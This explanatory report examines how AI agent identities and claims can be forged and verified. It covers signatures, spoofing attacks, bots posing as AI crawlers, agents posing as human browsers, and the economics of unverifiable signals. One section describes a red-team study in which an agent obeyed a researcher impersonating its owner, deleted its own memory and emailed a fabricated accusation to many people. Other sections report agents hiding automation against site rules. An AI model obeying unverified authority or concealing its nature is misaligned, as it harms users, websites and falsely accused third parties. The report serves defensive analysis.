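# Verifying the identity of AI agents and the claims attached to it

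## What does an agent's ID contain, and which parts can be forged?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person or an organisation, such as browsing, buying goods, filling in forms or calling other software. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent, unlike a chatbot that deals only with its user, also deals directly with outside parties such as a flight-booking website. Those parties need to know whose agent is contacting them and what it is for. Some agents answer these questions by sending an identifier and a set of claims with their requests. The identifier is a string that refers to the agent, and the claims are statements attached to it. Together they make up an agent ID.

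An ID can help only with agents that present one, and many don't. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, observes that some cloud-based agents now sign their traffic, while other agents work inside the customer's own browser or app, where a service may see only an ordinary logged-in customer.

### Who relies on an agent ID

A defender is any person or agent that uses identity data to admit, limit, block, investigate or attribute an agent's activity. Examples include a website's manager, an incident responder who later reads the site's logs, and an agent that inspects another agent's ID before handing over data.

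*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical agent that recommends media and products across many services, then malfunctions and begins to spam discussion forums. Each service reads the agent's ID, blocks the agent and notifies its operator, the company or person that runs it (the paper's term is "deployer"). The operator receives several complaints about the same identifier, investigates, and can shut the agent down. Without the ID, a service could still cancel the agent's access token, but that token has no meaning for other services, so the agent could continue elsewhere.

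In another case, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents, perhaps with different operators, to make the calls. If each sub-agent's ID links back to the agent that created it, police can follow the links from a victim's call record to the person behind the scheme. Chan and colleagues say police could also trace IP addresses through internet providers, so the IDs would mostly save time.

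In both cases the defender acts on the ID as though it were true. The same paper warns that if IDs became common without verification, attackers could pass off their agents as other people's, and users could face false accusations.

### A shopping agent and its ID

In an invented example, a company called Larkfield runs a shopping agent named Pantry, and a customer, Ines, has asked Pantry to restock her kitchen. When Pantry reaches an online shop, it presents an ID with the following contents.

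| Part of the ID | Pantry's entry | A decision the shop could base on it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | pantry:4471 | Which requests belong together, and which copy to block |
| Name | Pantry | Whether to apply the shop's rules for that product |
| Operator | Larkfield | Whom to contact, or blame, after a problem |
| Model | Tern 2 | Whether known weaknesses of the model call for extra care |
| Purpose | Buying household goods for one customer | Whether to exempt the agent from limits on automated traffic |
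| Spending limit | $200 per order | Whether to accept an order without asking the customer |
| Safety certificate | Passed a security test by the auditor Northgate | Whether to let the agent handle sensitive data |

The identifier follows a format that Chan and colleagues suggested. Its first half is the same for every copy of Pantry, and its second half identifies the instance working for Ines. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user and history. Instances of the same agent can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, one has malfunctioned, or an attacker has hijacked one through prompt injection (instructions planted in text that the agent reads). A shop that can tell instances apart can block instance 4471 and keep selling to the rest.

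"Identity" can also refer to things other than the instance. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four types and argues that conflating them leads to mismatched solutions. In Pantry's case, the model is Tern 2, which other companies may also use. The agent is Tern 2 as Larkfield has configured it, with particular instructions and tools. The workload is the process now running on some server. Delegated identity is the authority that Ines has handed over. Proof about one of these can leave the others unverified. For example, a shop might establish that a request came from Larkfield's server and still not know which model runs there.

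What else an agent ID should contain is unsettled. Chan and colleagues would allow any information that could be useful to the other side, including past incidents, evaluation results and links to the agents that created this one. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) is a more detailed proposal, with fields for the agent's keys, its creator and owner, its software version, a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters, creation and expiry dates, and optionally the software it depends on and the data used to train it. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues were still asking the public which metadata is essential to an agent's identity, and whether it should be fixed or change with the task, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).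 The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference notice that also mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST's first effort will focus on agents inside enterprises and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it won't cover the shop's situation when Pantry turns up.

### Four conditions and three attacks

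As plain text, every line of Pantry's ID is open to forgery. Anyone can type "Larkfield" into a request. Chan and colleagues set out four conditions that must hold before a party can trust an ID to describe the agent in front of it:

1. The ID that the party received is the same as the one its author created.
2. The stated author really is the author.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that is presenting it.
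4. The party trusts the author.

An attacker can break any of the first three, and the paper names an attack for each.

Tampering breaks the first condition. Larkfield issues the ID with a limit of $200, and someone who controls a relay between Larkfield and the shop changes the figure to $2,000. The shop then accepts an order for far more than Ines agreed to. Most of the ID is still genuine, which makes the change hard to notice.

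ID spoofing breaks the second. The attacker doesn't need a genuine Pantry ID. They build a bot that tries out stolen card numbers, write an ID for it from scratch, and name Larkfield as the operator. If the shop trusts Larkfield, it lets the bot in. When the fraud is discovered, the shop's records point to Larkfield, and an investigator who relies on them starts with the wrong company.

Instance spoofing breaks the third. The attacker gets the real ID of instance 4471, perhaps from a shop's leaked logs, and attaches it to their own bot. Larkfield did write this ID, and nobody has altered it, but it describes the agent that works for Ines rather than the bot. The harm is also narrower than in ID spoofing, because an investigator would trace the bot's actions to a particular customer's agent, not just to Larkfield.

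*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) applies the same three attacks to delegation tokens, which record what a user has allowed an agent to do. The tamperer alters the scope of the permission, the ID spoofer shifts responsibility onto someone else, and the instance spoofer takes a token meant for one agent or user and uses it for another. The paper ties each token to a scan of the user's face so that the user cannot later deny having issued it.

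### How a signature check works

The usual defence against forgery is the digital signature, which depends on a pair of keys, each a very large number. Larkfield keeps its private key secret and lets anyone have the matching public key. The two are mathematically related, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

The other ingredient is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. According to NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms, an approved hash function must make it infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, or to find two different inputs that produce the same output. The hash therefore serves as a fingerprint of the text, so if one digit of Pantry's spending limit changes, the hash changes too.

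Suppose that *m* is the text of Pantry's ID and H(*m*) its hash. In a typical scheme the check goes as follows.

1. Larkfield computes H(*m*) and combines it with the private key to produce a signature, *s*.
2. Pantry sends the shop both *m* and *s*.
3. The shop computes the hash of the text that actually arrived, which may or may not still be *m*.
4. The shop feeds that hash, the signature *s* and Larkfield's public key into a verification procedure. The procedure returns "valid" only if *s* came from Larkfield's private key and from that same hash.

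The tamperer who changed $200 to $2,000 fails at the last step, because the altered text has a different hash that the old signature does not match, and the tamperer cannot make a new signature without the private key. The card-testing bot also fails, because its author can write Larkfield's name but lacks the private key needed to sign as Larkfield.

Chan and colleagues propose using TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure websites, to protect against tampering, and signatures to protect against ID spoofing. TLS protects a message between two machines, but agents' calls often pass through more than two. Otsuka and colleagues note that the original caller's identity is not visible beyond the end of the first TLS connection. A signature on the ID itself stays with it along the whole route.

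This assumes that the shop has the right public key. An attacker could generate a new key pair, label the public key "Larkfield" and sign a false ID that passes every step. Public-key certificates are meant to prevent this. In a certificate, a third party called the certificate authority states which name a public key belongs to and signs that statement with its own private key. Browsers already use certificates to check that a website's domain is authentic, and signed web requests from agents likewise depend on the site finding the right key. The shop must then trust that the certificate authority checked the identity of whoever requested the certificate.

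This procedure does not stop instance spoofing. The attacker who copied instance 4471's ID also copied its signature, and the pair still verifies because neither has changed. NIST notes that a digital signature does not protect against replay, the reuse of a genuine message in a setting its signer did not intend. To prevent this, Larkfield could give instance 4471 its own key pair and include the public key in the signed ID. The shop would then send a random number it has never used before, and the agent would sign it with its private key. A bot with only a copy of the ID could not do this.

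The weak point of that remedy is the instance's private key. Otsuka and colleagues stress that, because an agent is software, anyone with access to a container image or a key can make unlimited, cryptographically identical copies of the agent. Chan and colleagues suggested binding the ID to particular outputs of the instance instead, with the methods that publishers use to record the origin of images. They offered this as an illustration and did not specify a design.

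### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who someone is. With a digital signature, this means showing control of a private key. Authorization determines what that party may do. People can easily mistake an agent's successful authentication for authorization.

Loosemore separates them into three checks that a service should run on every consequential request. The service first checks who sent the request by looking for the operator's signature. It then checks whether the person's permission covers this exact action, and whether it has expired or the person has cancelled it. Finally, it applies its own limits, such as capping amounts or asking the customer to confirm again before anything unusual. If Pantry orders $150 worth of saucepans, Larkfield's signature passes the first check, but it doesn't show that Ines wanted saucepans or oblige the shop to sell them.

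The spending limit fits awkwardly in Pantry's ID, because it concerns authorization and the ID supports authentication. Larkfield's signature shows that Larkfield stated a limit of $200, but the authority to spend the money belongs to Ines, so evidence of her consent has to come from her in some form. A grant of authority from a person or an organisation to an agent is called delegation.

Otsuka and colleagues point out that even a perfectly authenticated agent can exceed its mandate right after the check, for instance because it reads a web page containing a prompt injection. Instance 4471 would have the same keys and ID before and after the hijacking.

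### Signed claims that are false

Chan and colleagues call an ID verifiable if it withstands the three attacks. They say accuracy is a separate matter and leave it out of scope. W3C, the main standards body for the web, makes the same distinction in its *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), which describes how to package signed claims: "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein."

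How much this matters depends on the claim. Larkfield chose the name Pantry and assigned the number 4471, so its signature is about the strongest evidence possible for those two entries. Larkfield also knows which model it runs, but the shop has to take its word for that. The purpose is a statement about future behaviour, and Larkfield could be wrong about it without lying. Larkfield did not carry out the test behind the safety certificate, so the shop would want a credential, which is a statement signed by the auditor. The shop would then have to ask how good the auditor's test was.

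Some false claims in an ID are honest mistakes. Chan and colleagues mention that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card, which describes the model. An ID that linked to that card would have passed every cryptographic check while describing an older system. Other false claims are deliberate and can come from a genuine agent. *AgentDID* (2026), a proposal for authentication between agents, treats forging an agent's identity and forging its state as separate problems. An attacker forges state by controlling or compromising an agent and making it report false or outdated information about its workload or capabilities.

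The signer of an ID can also lie in it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), which proposes identification metadata for agents, acknowledges that signatures make impersonation harder but do not stop a bad actor with their own signing key from declaring a false intent. Instead of impersonating Larkfield, such a person could found a company, obtain a certificate in its name and sign an ID stating that a card-testing bot's purpose is to buy household goods. The ID would be unaltered, come from its stated author and be attached to the right instance. It would fail only the fourth condition, trust in the author, which Chan and colleagues set aside because of limited space and the complexity of the social questions involved.

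## What has happened when defenders believed false identities?

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from software that used the name of a popular consumer AI agent. The visits came from a credential stuffing operation, in which attackers test stolen pairs of usernames and passwords in bulk. In the opposite case that autumn, a genuine agent signed in to a telecom carrier's site while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Pogorelec (2026) reported both cases in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, using data collected by Cequence, which sells bot management software and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

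Neither deception required skill in cryptography. Software usually identifies itself to a website in the user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request. The string isn't signed, so an attacker can write the name of OpenAI's crawler there, and an agent can write "Chrome".

A defender who believes a false identity may let an attacker in (false admission) or mistake an agent for a person (hidden automation). An agent may obey someone posing as its owner (false authority), and an investigator may blame the wrong party (false attribution). Most of the figures on false admission and hidden automation come from companies that sell bot protection.

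### Attackers behind an agent's name

At the marketplace, every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors. There were about one and a half times as many of these visits as genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. The attackers presumably chose the name because some sites treat well-known agents leniently. Pogorelec doesn't report that this marketplace treated them leniently, or that any of the stolen passwords worked. The case therefore documents a large attempt to get in under a false identity, and the data come only from Cequence.

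Other attackers have posed as AI bots while searching websites for exposed secrets. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor who posed as 32 different AI bots. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* that the names included OpenAI and Claude crawlers, and that the scanner was searching for credentials, private keys and cloud configuration files. GreyNoise, a threat intelligence company, found scanners at 824 addresses that looked for credential files under the name of Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot. According to PPC Land, the scanners forged two Amazon crawler names in even greater volume, and neither name matches the one Amazon documents. A site could have caught those two forgeries by checking the names against Amazon's documentation, without any signature.

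DataDome, another bot-detection vendor, sent requests from a spoofed agent and found that 79.7% of websites let them through without blocking or challenging them, while 17.8% stopped them. DataDome concluded that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a legitimate agent from an attacker posing as one. The figures don't establish that, because a site that admits every visitor would let the spoofed agent through without relying on its claimed identity.

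The test lacked a comparison with a bot that had no famous name, but *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) provides one for a different set of sites. Its researchers sent requests from a campus network under various names. Depending on the AI name used, 17.7 to 27.8% of sites denied access, compared with 5.7% for an unknown research bot. A well-known AI name therefore made refusal more likely on those sites. A forger could still benefit in ways that refusal counts don't measure. DataDome says many security systems give "good AI" traffic higher rate limits and exempt it from challenges.

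Survey evidence suggests that impostors are a common problem but can't measure it well, because respondents can report only the impostors they noticed. Fingerprint, a device intelligence company, surveyed 300 leaders in US financial services between June and August 2026. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 79% had detected malicious bots impersonating AI assistants or search crawlers. About 95% were confident that they could tell genuine assistants from impostors, but only 45% reported detecting and mitigating spoofed traffic in real time.

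None of these accounts names a company that lost money or data because it believed a forged agent name, but they show that attackers think such names are worth using.

### How often the names are false

Estimates of the forgery rate differ widely. HUMAN Security, which also sells bot protection, found that 5.7% of the traffic presenting an AI crawler's name was spoofed. The rate was around 16.7% for ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software gives when it opens a page at a user's request. According to HUMAN, many sites allow certain bots because they expect to benefit from the visits, and attackers prefer to use those bots' names. DataDome's highest rate for any bot was far lower, nearly 2.4% for PerplexityBot, according to TechIntelPro. The two companies have different customers, and each decides for itself what counts as a forgery.

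The academic study *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) checked whether at least 90% of the traffic under a bot's name came from one network. If so, it treated traffic under that name from any other network as probably forged. It found such traffic under the names of 18 bots. The numbers were mostly small, such as 33 of 9,103 visits (0.4%) for Googlebot and 381 of 15,132 (2.5%) for Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu.

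The rule can miss forgeries and flag real crawlers. ClaudeBot's main network in the study was Amazon's cloud, where anyone can rent a server, so a forger who rented one there would have passed as genuine. A real crawler that sometimes used a second network would have looked like a forgery.

*Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026), a study of one website's logs, shows how much the count of false identities depends on the definition. The study first counted the requests it could not verify as coming from the named service, then counted how many of those also came from outside the networks listed for the company.

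| Name in the request | Unverified | Unverified and from outside the listed networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| ClaudeBot | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Googlebot | 45.3% | 1.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 50.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude-User | 99.8% | 13.1% |
| Perplexity-User | 100% | 99.1% |

A defender who treated every unverified request as a forgery would have concluded that half of the ChatGPT-User traffic was fake, although nearly all of that half came from OpenAI's listed networks. For Googlebot, 85.3% of the unverified log entries from Google's network had a verified entry for the same page within a minute. The researchers think these were probably second log entries for the same visit, but they don't know the cause. Blocking the unverified requests could have blocked the real services.

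The study verified none of the table's Perplexity-User requests. It could not determine whether they came from Perplexity running its software elsewhere or from other people using the name.

### Agents that look like people

The telecom carrier's unexplained traffic began the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from roughly 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills, checked whether devices were eligible for trade-in and added new ones to shopping carts.

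A browser update exposed the false identity. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but its share of the unexplained traffic went from almost nothing to around 98% in about 48 hours. A company that manages a fleet of browsers in the cloud can update them all at once, whereas thousands of people update their own computers at different times.

The false browser label did not completely hide the automation from the carrier's defences. They scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring. As with the marketplace, Cequence is the only source of the data. Vendors' descriptions of a case can also vary. Pogorelec writes that Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorized login attempts at a consumer brand in 31 days, while Cequence describes what appears to be the same case as 3.51 million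 "AI-agent requests".

Pogorelec doesn't name the carrier's agent, but the description would fit Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in September. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that Muse appears on networks as a Chrome browser. HUMAN Security attributed 59% of October's agent requests to Muse, according to Rijo (2026) in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*. Muse is still easy to distinguish from a human visitor. In a DataDome sample that Abu-Fadel describes, 99.3% of its requests came from cloud and content delivery infrastructure, which few people use to browse.

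Defenders who block hidden automation often risk shutting out innocent customers. Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention vendor, reported that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it saw between July and September 2026 included no verified identity disclosure. One agent, Instinct, used techniques common among attackers, and 96.8% of its sessions looked medium or high risk. Yet Arkose linked no session from Instinct or from Muse, another agent, to an attack. A bank that blocked every suspicious session would have turned away people who had only asked software to help them. These figures depend on Arkose's own judgement of which sessions were legitimate.

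Evidence from outside the security industry also suggests that non-disclosure is common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026, examined the documentation of 30 prominent agents. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that they tell users or third parties by default that they are AI. Only seven published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that websites could use to check them. Six explicitly used browser-like strings and residential or local addresses, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. The index relies mainly on what developers say about their products, so it can't show how many websites were misled.

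### The dispute over Perplexity's crawling

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of concealing some of its crawling. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed. Each domain's robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may fetch, forbade them to fetch anything. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about the domains, the service gave details of their contents.

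Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, the site then received requests that appeared to come from Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and from changing networks. Cloudflare estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawlers. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

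Perplexity replied that most of the traffic Cloudflare had attributed to it belonged to BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also objected to the word "crawling", arguing that software that opens a page to answer a question a user has just asked acts for that user, unlike a crawler that collects pages in advance.

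The two companies' estimates differ by a factor of at least 65, and outsiders can't check them without Cloudflare's traffic data. The experiment with the new domains is better evidence than the daily totals because it doesn't depend on working out who sent millions of anonymous requests. It supports the charge that Perplexity's service obtained pages against the sites' instructions, but it doesn't show how often this happened. Perplexity conceded in its response that some of its requests came through a third party's browsers.

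If Cloudflare is right, this is a case of hidden automation. If Perplexity is right about the volume, it is mostly a case of false attribution, in which Cloudflare saw requests without a usable identity and assigned them to the wrong company. Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cloudflare offers tools for controlling AI crawlers and Perplexity's product depends on reading other people's pages. The 2026 log study doesn't settle the dispute, because the unverified Perplexity-User requests could have come from Perplexity or an impostor. Amazon has also sued Perplexity over agents that allegedly forged the user-agent string to pose as human users. PPC Land reports that the case is before the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court.

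### An agent that obeyed a false owner

A defender that is an AI agent has to decide whose instructions to follow. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants, and talked to people mainly through the chat platform Discord. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

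One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash identified the requests as suspicious, refused, and said that such matters should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the display name didn't match the user ID, which stays the same when a Discord user changes their display name, and refused again.

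The researcher next opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded in it. It inferred from the display name and the tone of the messages that it was dealing with its owner, and didn't check further. It began preparing to shut itself down, as the researcher instructed, and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of dealings with people. The researcher was then able to change the agent's name and reassign administrative access.

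The proposed fix is to put the owner's permanent user ID, as well as the display name, into the agent's standing instructions. Ash could then have checked the newcomer's ID against the owner's in every channel. The fix works only on Discord and relies on Discord having already authenticated the account. Shapira and colleagues note that it becomes much harder when an agent works across several platforms that share no stable identifier.

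False authority can also harm people outside the conversation. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same trick to tell Ash that a man called "Haman Harasha" was threatening Chris and others. The accusation was invented. Ash emailed the warning to its full mailing list and beyond. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but a temporary suspension happened to prevent it. Within minutes, study participants were asking about the message.

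Academic researchers documented the deception in detail. Their evidence shows that the attack can work, but there were too few trials to tell how often it would. Ash ran on one model, Kimi K2.5, and its operators had deliberately given it broad powers and unrestricted use of tools.

### Evidence planted for investigators

No investigator in the cases so far publicly blamed an AI company for an impostor's attack. The best-known precedent for that mistake involves ordinary malware. On 9 February 2018, during the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive program disabled computers belonging to the organisers. It disrupted the Wi-Fi and took down the official website, so some spectators could not print their tickets. Researchers named it Olympic Destroyer.

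Analysts looked for clues to the makers of Olympic Destroyer in the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's development tools insert into the programs they build. The header records which versions of the tools were used. Programmers rarely look at it or alter it, so it can serve as a fingerprint of their working environment. The security company Kaspersky found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's data-wiping component exactly matched one from malware by Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. It matched no other file in Kaspersky's collection, clean or malicious. From this and other similarities, Kaspersky's researchers preliminarily concluded that Lazarus was responsible.

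Kaspersky's researchers re-examined the header after some of what they found at an affected site in South Korea did not fit Lazarus's usual methods. The header listed an old version of Microsoft's compiler, but the code contained traces of a newer one, so the header could not have come from the build that produced the program. Somebody had copied it from Lazarus's malware. Kaspersky published the finding in March 2018. The copying resembles what is called instance spoofing when discussing agent IDs, because the header data were genuine but belonged to another program.

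Some researchers also saw similarities to the code of Chinese groups, and Cisco's Talos research team warned that the conflicting evidence might be deliberate. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer. Kaspersky discovered the forged header, and other analysts could check the finding by comparing the header with the code in their own copies of the malware, whereas Cequence's cases rest on private traffic data.

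## When is an unverified identity worse than none?

The forged header in Olympic Destroyer could mislead only analysts who gave it weight. Similarly, the names that agents send to websites can do harm only through what defenders do with them. A website that ignores the names is as safe as it would be if agents sent none.

### Free information and the ideal reasoner

In 1967 the mathematician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker never expects to lose by making a free observation before choosing. Ahmed and Salow set out the proof in *Don't Look Now*, and it is easy to apply to a website. A site that reads the names on requests can pick the best treatment for requests that carry a certain name and the best treatment for the rest. It can still treat both groups alike, as it would have without reading the names. The best pair of treatments is therefore at least as good, on average,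 as the best single treatment, although the name may mislead the site in a particular case.

The proof assumes, as Ahmed and Salow stress, that making the observation does not affect the events on which the decision's success depends. They also mention Geanakoplos, who showed earlier that the result can fail for people who take signals at face value. A site that lets known names through without checking them has both problems. It takes the name "Pantry" to mean that the sender is Pantry, when the string shows only that the sender typed "Pantry". Its leniency also gives attackers a reason to type that name.

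### How much a name proves

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a name should change the site's opinion of a request:

likelihood ratio = P(name | honest) / P(name | hostile)

The likelihood ratio is the share of honest requests that carry the name divided by the share of hostile requests that carry it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is honest after the site sees the name equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged.

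Suppose a shop receives 10,000 requests in a day, of which 200 are hostile. Of the 9,800 honest requests, 1,000 come from copies of Pantry, the invented shopping agent, and 8,800 come from visitors who don't use Pantry's name. About 10% of honest requests therefore carry the name. Before the shop reads any names, the odds that a request is honest are 49 to 1.

If 1% of the attackers copy the name, the ratio is about 10, and the odds that a request from "Pantry" is honest are 500 to 1. If 10% copy it, the ratio is about one and the shop learns nothing from the name. If half copy it, the ratio drops to 0.2. One in 11 requests under the name is then hostile, compared with one in 50 overall, so a shop that is lenient towards Pantry favours the riskier group.

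Many websites already treat an unproven name as a bad sign. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found that sites refused bots using famous AI names more often than an unknown bot. When Anthropic's own page-fetching service requested 180 pages that had refused an unverified bot using its name, it received 77% of them. The two differed in software as well as network address, so proof of identity may not explain the whole gap, but a general dislike of Anthropic's agents can't explain it.

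The same study found that 61% of the refusals that software received when using AI names on a campus network disappeared when it identified itself as Chrome. An honest operator without proof of identity therefore has a reason to stop using its AI name. If many do so, a smaller share of honest requests will carry the name, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

### What an exemption costs

The shop also runs a behaviour check, which looks for signs such as rapid password attempts. It catches 90% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. When the shop checks everyone, 20 of the 200 attacks pass, and 50 of Pantry's 1,000 honest requests are wrongly flagged.

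The shop now lets requests with Pantry's name skip the check, and half the attackers copy the name. Those 100 attacks all pass. The check covers the other 100 and misses 10 of them, so 110 attacks pass. The shop has avoided 50 false alarms and let in 90 more attacks.

The exemption is worthwhile only if 50 false alarms cost more than 90 missed attacks, so a false alarm must cost more than 1.8 times as much as a missed attack. Few shops could meet that condition, since a false alarm might make a customer confirm an order while a missed attack might empty an account.

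For other numbers, let *H* be the number of hostile requests, *s* the share of them that copy the name, and *N* the number of honest requests under the name. The check catches a share *d* of hostile requests and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest ones. The exemption lets in *dsH* more attacks and avoids *fN* false alarms, so it pays only if

*A* / *M* > *dsH* / (*fN*)

The table applies this to the shop, where 20 attacks pass without an exemption.

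| Attackers who copy the name | Likelihood ratio | Attacks that pass with the exemption | A false alarm must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.2 | 22 | 0.04 missed attacks |
| 5% | 2.0 | 29 | 0.18 missed attacks |
| 10% | 1.0 | 38 | 0.36 missed attacks |
| 50% | 0.2 | 110 | 1.8 missed attacks |
| 100% | 0.1 | 200 | 3.6 missed attacks |

Even a shop that met the 1.8 condition would have no reason to exempt only visitors with the Pantry name. Exempting the visitors without the name would also let in 90 more attacks, but it would avoid 440 false alarms. A shop that minded false alarms that much should drop the check for everyone. When the likelihood ratio is below one, a shop has no reason to be more lenient toward visitors with the name, however it weighs false alarms against missed attacks.

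The shop could easily miss this danger when it designs the rule. Before the exemption exists, attackers gain little by calling themselves Pantry, so the shop's logs may match the 1% row of the table. The exemption then gives attackers a reason to use the name, which moves the shop to a lower row.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives a general model of this feedback. A designer, such as a search engine, bases decisions on data people can manipulate, such as the text of their websites. The more weight the designer gives the data, the more people manipulate it and the less informative it becomes.

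In the paper's illustration, a designer who looks only at data from before the manipulation gives the signal a weight of 1. If the designer keeps re-estimating as people respond, the weight settles at 0.7. A designer who can commit to a rule in advance does better with a weight of, say, 0.6, because a lower weight discourages manipulation, even though the resulting data would justify 0.75. These numbers don't transfer to agent names, which anyone can copy in full, but the mechanism is the same, so a shop should probably rely on a name less than its current logs would justify.

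### When the attacker chooses whom to frame

An investigator who finds the name of Larkfield, Pantry's operator, in the log of a fraud should compare how likely the name would be to appear if Larkfield were responsible with how likely it would be if someone else were. If Pantry had merely malfunctioned, it would probably have identified itself truthfully. But if Larkfield had planned the fraud, it would have had good reason to leave its name out, while an outsider looking for a scapegoat would have put a name in. In a deliberate attack, an unverified name may therefore be no evidence against its owner.

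Even if unverified names were usually right in past cases, that offers little protection against an attacker who wants to frame someone. The attacker can pick a company that the investigator already suspects, so the forged name looks like confirmation. Someone could also misbehave under Pantry's name to make shops block Pantry.

An investigator who treats the names in a log as true saves time when they are genuine, but when they are forged, harms an innocent party and gives the real culprit time to get away. As with the break-even condition, the practice is worthwhile only if the time saved outweighs that harm. With no name in the log, the investigator would start more slowly but wouldn't begin by accusing someone.

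Chan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on unverified IDs could lead to false accusations. Innocent users might lack the money or expertise to defend themselves and point out flaws in the ID system. They recommend that IDs not be the sole or conclusive evidence in an investigation, and say that everyone who can see an ID should be able to learn when it has been compromised.

### Cheap talk

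Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) developed the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In it, a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that, in a sense, the messages carry more information when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

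Wolitzky's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024) cover the extremes. If both sides want the same outcome, the sender can reveal everything and the receiver can believe it. If the receiver chooses between two actions and the sender prefers the same one whatever the truth is, no message can be informative in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Every cheap talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them.

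At a shop's login page, honest and hostile agents both want the shop to let them in. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, proves that cheap talk fails in a situation like this. Every type of sender in its model does better when the receiver is more likely to cooperate. If one message made cooperation more likely, good and bad senders would all choose it, and it would no longer distinguish them. At the shop, attackers would move towards the 100% row of the table as long as the exemption lasted. The shop's best response is to withdraw the exemption, which brings successful attacks back to 20.

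*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the skills that agents advertise to one another. An unreliable agent can publish the same description as a reliable one, so callers can only trust both at an average level. Reliability then earns its provider nothing extra, and good providers stop investing in it. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 as the market for lemons. Mittal's argument is theoretical and includes no new measurements of agent markets. It implies that unverified claims can harm honest providers even if no caller takes the claims at face value.

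### How a signature changes the incentives

A signal can separate honest senders from dishonest ones if it is harder for the dishonest to send. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) illustrates this with education. One group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and a second group is worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. A level of education *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2, in money and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

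Less productive workers skip the education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, so *y*\* must be above 1. More productive workers get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is greater than 1, so *y*\* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the workers correctly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A user-agent string is free for every sender, so it can't sort senders in this way.

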